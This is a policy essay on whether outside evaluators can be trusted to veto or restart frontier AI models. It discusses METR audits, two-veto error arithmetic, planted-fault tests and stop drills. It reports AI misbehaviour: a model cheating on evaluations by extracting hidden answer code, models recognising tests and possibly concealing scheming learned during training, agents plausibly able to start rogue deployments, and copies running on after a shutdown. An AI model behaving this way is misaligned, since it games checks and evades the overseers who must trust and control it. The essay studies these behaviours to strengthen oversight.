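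The Commerce Department has already approved one restart, when it lifted its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It took 18 days, which was fast enough to be practical, but its reasons were secret, so other developers couldn't learn what it would expect from them.

For now, an outside reviewer that neither built the failed test nor investigated the accident could decide under a contract. If no reviewer is available, the developer's board could decide, provided its directors see the evidence and record their reasons. A public agency could take over once it has the legal power and staff to do so.

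The main danger of requiring an outsider's permission to restart is that staff will hesitate to stop anything. On 27 June OpenAI's staff chose not to stop a test even though they could have restarted it themselves. The rule should therefore depend on what the model did, not on whether anyone stopped it. An engineer who pauses a run on a hunch could resume it without outside permission. If an agent has broken into another organisation or taken control of an internal system, review would be compulsory whether or not anyone had paused it, so the developer could not avoid review by letting the agent run on.

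## Whether outsiders judge well enough, and how trust could be measured

If a developer needs an outsider's permission to release or restart a model, a lot depends on the outsider's judgement. Outside evaluators have tested frontier models since 2023, and their reports give a fair idea of what they can find out, but no public record shows how often their judgements are wrong.

### One model, three results

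In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. METR usually measures this with the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

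| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether a model can do software work without cheating. But a model that steals the answer has shown some skill at getting into places it shouldn't, and that skill matters when assessing risks like the Hugging Face break-in.

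METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI, the company METR was checking, had supplied those scores.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to behave much better, because it might have learned to hide its faults. METR says traditional pre-release testing can't rule this out, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

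### What tests can and cannot establish

Other researchers also acknowledge the limits of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results vary more once a model uses tools or works with other agents. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned that models now recognise tests so well that evaluators are losing the ability to see how models act when they think nobody is watching. In November, METR researchers reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

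Lack of time makes these problems worse. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies loss of control, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

Evaluators are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network once has shown that it can. One that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have held back, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. An outsider who reports a danger therefore deserves more confidence than one who reports finding none. This favours letting outsiders block a release over treating their approval as proof of safety. Mallen does think there is strong evidence against one danger, that current models are gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

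A test of the finished model can also miss what happened during training. Apollo Research argues that a model may start scheming partway through training and then learn to conceal it before the final version, which is the only one most outsiders test. Apollo has compared saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the automatic grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later version 87%. This is one scenario from one run, but testing a single version could not have revealed the change.

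### What deeper access adds

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR its most capable internal model, the model's raw reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it very hard to stop.

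Under the study's terms, any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, so readers can't know whether any did. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore useful for understanding the industry's general condition, but it gives almost no help in deciding which developer deserves more freedom.

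The best evidence that outsiders can add something comes from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI helps it make two years of progress in one, and in August it reported that its models had not reached it. METR estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better successors). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

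The two judgements don't rule out that Anthropic was right, since the range extends well below two and the October estimate came three months after those models. But the disagreement matters because Anthropic had planned stronger security and monitoring once it crossed the line.

Readers can't easily judge who was right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

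### What a second veto would add

An outsider can be a worse judge than the developer and still improve the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would wrongly release 20% of unsafe models, an outside reviewer would miss 30%, and either can block a release. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the reviewer is no more likely to miss an unsafe model that the developer missed than any other unsafe model. The reviewer then catches 70% of the unsafe models that the developer misses, and only 6% of all unsafe models are released (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06).

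Requiring both the developer and the reviewer to approve a model also blocks more safe models. If the developer wrongly blocks 5% of them and the reviewer 15%, a safe model has a 0.95 × 0.85 chance of passing both, or about 81%. The other 19% are blocked, compared with 5% when the developer decides alone.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 10 models in every 100 are unsafe, the second veto stops 1.4 more unsafe models and about 13 more safe ones, or roughly nine wrong blocks for each dangerous release it prevents. Nine wrong blocks are worth accepting if each delays a model by two weeks and a dangerous release could kill people. If each one kept a useful model out of hospitals for a year, nine might be too many.

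The calculation weakens the argument that developers should decide alone because they know their models best. The developer in this example makes both kinds of mistake less often than the outsider, but adding the outsider's veto still cuts dangerous releases by more than two-thirds.

### When both make the same mistakes

The gain shrinks if the two parties tend to miss the same things. A reviewer that reruns the developer's tests will probably miss any problem those tests don't detect. One that relies on the developer's data, as METR partly did with GPT-5.6 Sol, will repeat any error in the data. Both parties may also misjudge a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

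People's backgrounds can have the same effect. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths with the developers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Such ties can bias reviewers, and even unbiased reviewers may have learned to look for the same dangers as the developers they know.

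In the table below, the developer and the reviewer keep the error rates from the example. Only the overlap between their errors changes.

| Who can block | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 20% | 5% |
| Either, with independent errors | 6% | 19% |
| Either, when the reviewer makes most of the developer's mistakes too | 15% | 17% |
| Either, when the reviewer makes all of the developer's mistakes too | 20% | 15% |

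The third row assumes that the reviewer misses three-quarters of the unsafe models the developer misses and repeats three-fifths of the developer's wrong blocks. In the last row, the second veto catches no additional unsafe models and triples the number of safe models blocked.

A weaker reviewer with its own methods can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that uses the developer's. If a reviewer missed half of all unsafe models but its errors were independent of the developer's, 10% of unsafe models would get through, compared with 15% in the third row. A regulator choosing reviewers should consider how much their methods differ from the developer's as well as how skilled they are.

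Secret tests are one way to keep methods separate. In August, AVERI published a trial in which it tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on questions that Google could not see, while Google kept the model's files hidden from AVERI. Google can't train a model to pass questions it has never seen. The test ran inside a sealed computing environment whose code both sides had approved. But MINT Research reports that AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and that Google's own services verified part of the seal. The trial also covered only one small model on one chip, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for a frontier model.

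### Why a clean record proves little

All of these error rates are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Learning them by waiting to see how a reviewer's decisions turn out would take far too long.

Suppose a reviewer has examined 30 unsafe models and caught every one. A reviewer that misses one in ten would still manage this about 4% of the time, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times is 0.04. The record therefore only shows, at the usual 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below about 10%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the reviewer would need about 300 catches in a row. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the right limit.)

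METR's website lists 15 model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, three of them done without the developer's involvement (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). A developer that released a model every six weeks would take about three and a half years to reach 30 releases. But reviewing a safe model doesn't test whether the reviewer would catch an unsafe one. If a tenth of releases were unsafe, 30 useful trials would require 300 releases, or about 35 years, and by then the early models would be weak evidence about the latest ones.

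Developers can't prove that they judge well this way either. A company that has released 30 models without a disaster may have judged well, or it may have released several dangerous models that nobody happened to misuse.

### Planted faults and scored forecasts

Testers can create the missing trials by planting faults. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security reportedly got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Years without a hijacking had not revealed that the screeners missed so much.

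Anthropic researchers have done something similar with AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only query the model and had no access to its internals or training data. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the method could produce 30 trials in months instead of decades.

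Testers could also plant faults outside the model, such as by removing a week of logs from a safety file or putting a false claim about monitoring into a report, and see who notices. If they gave the same faults to the developer's safety staff and to the outside reviewer, working separately, they would learn how often each party misses a fault and how often both miss the same one, which are the figures used in the two-veto calculation.

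Both parties could cheat if they knew which faults to expect, so a third party would have to choose the faults and keep them secret. A harder problem is that planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in training. Reviewers might get good at spotting the kinds of faults testers tend to plant but stay bad at spotting the others.

Forecasts avoid this because they concern real events. Before a release, the developer and the reviewer could each state the probability that, for example, someone will publish a way around the model's safeguards within a month. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). If someone does break the safeguards, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and one of 60% scores 0.16. If nobody does, they score 0.01 and 0.36. A lower average over many questions is better, so if developers judge their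 models better than outsiders do, their scores should be consistently lower.

Expert outsiders have recently made at least one forecast that looks poor. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. METR later estimated a factor of about 2, with a range starting at 1.3, so Greenblatt may still have been nearly right. To its credit, METR published the estimate even though the result had surprised its own staff.

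A forecaster can improve its score by choosing easy questions, so someone else should write the questions. Nobody can score forecasts of a rare catastrophe in time to be useful, so the scores would have to come from smaller events, such as new jailbreaks and escapes from test environments. A party that predicts those well might still misjudge the largest risks.

### Changed decisions and contested redactions

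Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative measure of control is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. The count depends on both sides, because the reviewer has to find something worth changing and the developer has to listen.

METR's May review of Anthropic's February risk report comes close to an example. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used a model, and METR found that the company's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence supported it, so its challenge improved the argument for a decision without changing the decision.

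A tally of changes should count substantive changes separately from corrections to wording, or a developer could claim credit for accepting dozens of minor edits. A developer could also propose something reckless just to be seen backing down, and a reviewer could pad its record with trivial objections. An independent panel could reduce these problems by reading a sample of the cases and recording only changes to a release date, a safeguard or the terms of use.

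Counting redactions would be more misleading, because a developer that shows an evaluator less has less to redact. In October, METR reviewed another section of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Two weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on the speed of Anthropic's research. By a simple count, Anthropic would seem to have become much more secretive. But the October reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, whereas the later team had read extensive internal data and interviewed staff.

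It would be fairer to let an arbitrator who can read the full text rule on the redactions the evaluator contests, and to publish how often each side wins. A developer that loses most of these disputes has probably been hiding things, while an evaluator that loses most has been careless with secrets or too quick to complain. The count should include disputes settled in private, because either side could otherwise distort the record by settling the embarrassing ones.

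### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long a model takes to build and how long it takes to check, and both times need exact definitions. Build time runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Check time is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents the team decided in advance.

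Anthropic's recent models give a rough idea of how far outside review lags behind development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three internal models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. METR spent 11 weeks on its review and published its findings on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, the date of the models covered by the risk report. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more.

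Review debt, as Rosenbacke and colleagues call it, is the danger that builds up when a developer moves to the next model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one. A check that takes longer than training is not dangerous in itself, because reviewers can examine several models at once. Comparing the checking time with the training time shows how much pressure reviewers are under, and the developer's published rule on unfinished checks determines when it has to wait.

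Developers could overstate the time to build by counting months of preparation as training, or shorten the time to check by agreeing to a review so narrow that it misses the hard questions. A tired review team could also declare itself finished without having understood the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have the outside supervisor measure both times, record each stage of training separately, and publish any change in how it counts. These steps would not show that a review was good, because the length of a check does not determine its quality.

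### Whether the stop works

A power to stop a model may fail the first time someone needs it, for technical reasons or because nobody dares to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues include this in a four-part test for any developer that claims to be under control. The developer must provide:

- the name of the person who owns the decision
- the date on which the arrangement began or will begin
- a number that someone else can measure
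- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that this has not happened

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does fairly well on this test. It has a public starting date, and Zico Kolter testified to two formal delays, which provides a number and shows that the committee has used its power. But a committee doesn't count as a named person, and no independent observer has described either delay.

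A drill would provide better evidence. An outside reviewer could choose a harmless training run, order it stopped without warning, and time how long that takes. This would be an easy way to check OpenAI's claim that it can cut off a workload's output within 35 seconds. The reviewer could then search for copies still running. OpenAI found such copies six days after it thought it had shut everything down. The drill would prove much less if the developer chose the run and the hour, and no drill would show whether a board would hold back a model worth billions.

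The number of models a reviewer actually stops is a poor measure of its judgment. A reviewer may stop many models because it is vigilant or because the developer sends it bad ones. Rewarding a low number would be worse, since a reviewer could achieve it by never objecting.

### How much assurance an audit gives

AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, uses four AI Assurance Levels to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor still takes a good deal on trust. At level 2, the auditor gets deeper access and relies less on the company's own account, and level 3 goes further in the same direction. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

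METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol belongs near the bottom of such a scale, because METR had access to the model for a limited time and relied on OpenAI for much of what else it needed. METR's 11-week review at Anthropic was more thorough, but it was temporary, and METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. Nothing outsiders did in 2026 came near level 4.

The levels would help most by stopping a company from describing a brief test as an audit. A company could still advertise a high level it had earned on one unimportant system, so a certificate should specify what the auditor covered. The levels measure the auditor's access and methods, not its accuracy. An auditor with full access could still miss a fault, and planting faults for it to find is a better way to test that.

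### Being trusted and being trustworthy

A reviewer is trustworthy if its judgements are competent and honest, and trusted if people rely on them. People trusted Arthur Andersen until the autumn of 2001, although its audits of Enron had stopped being trustworthy before then. Conversely, a new evaluator may be excellent but have no influence because nobody has heard of it.

The measures in this section are meant to track whether outsiders deserve trust. Opinion polls, endorsements and the number of developers that hire an evaluator measure how much others trust it, and a developer could raise all three with good publicity. If outsiders gained authority when enough people trusted them, authority would go to the most persuasive evaluator, and a developer could keep its power by campaigning against them.

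METR has sometimes discouraged people from trusting it too much. It told readers of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation not to treat its work as robust formal oversight that the public can rely on, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block some of its conclusions. Rodriguez notes that METR also admits its Anthropic findings leave the public depending on its judgement more than is ideal. These admissions are good evidence that METR is honest but weaker evidence that it is competent, because an evaluator can be completely open about the limits of its work and still be wrong about the model.
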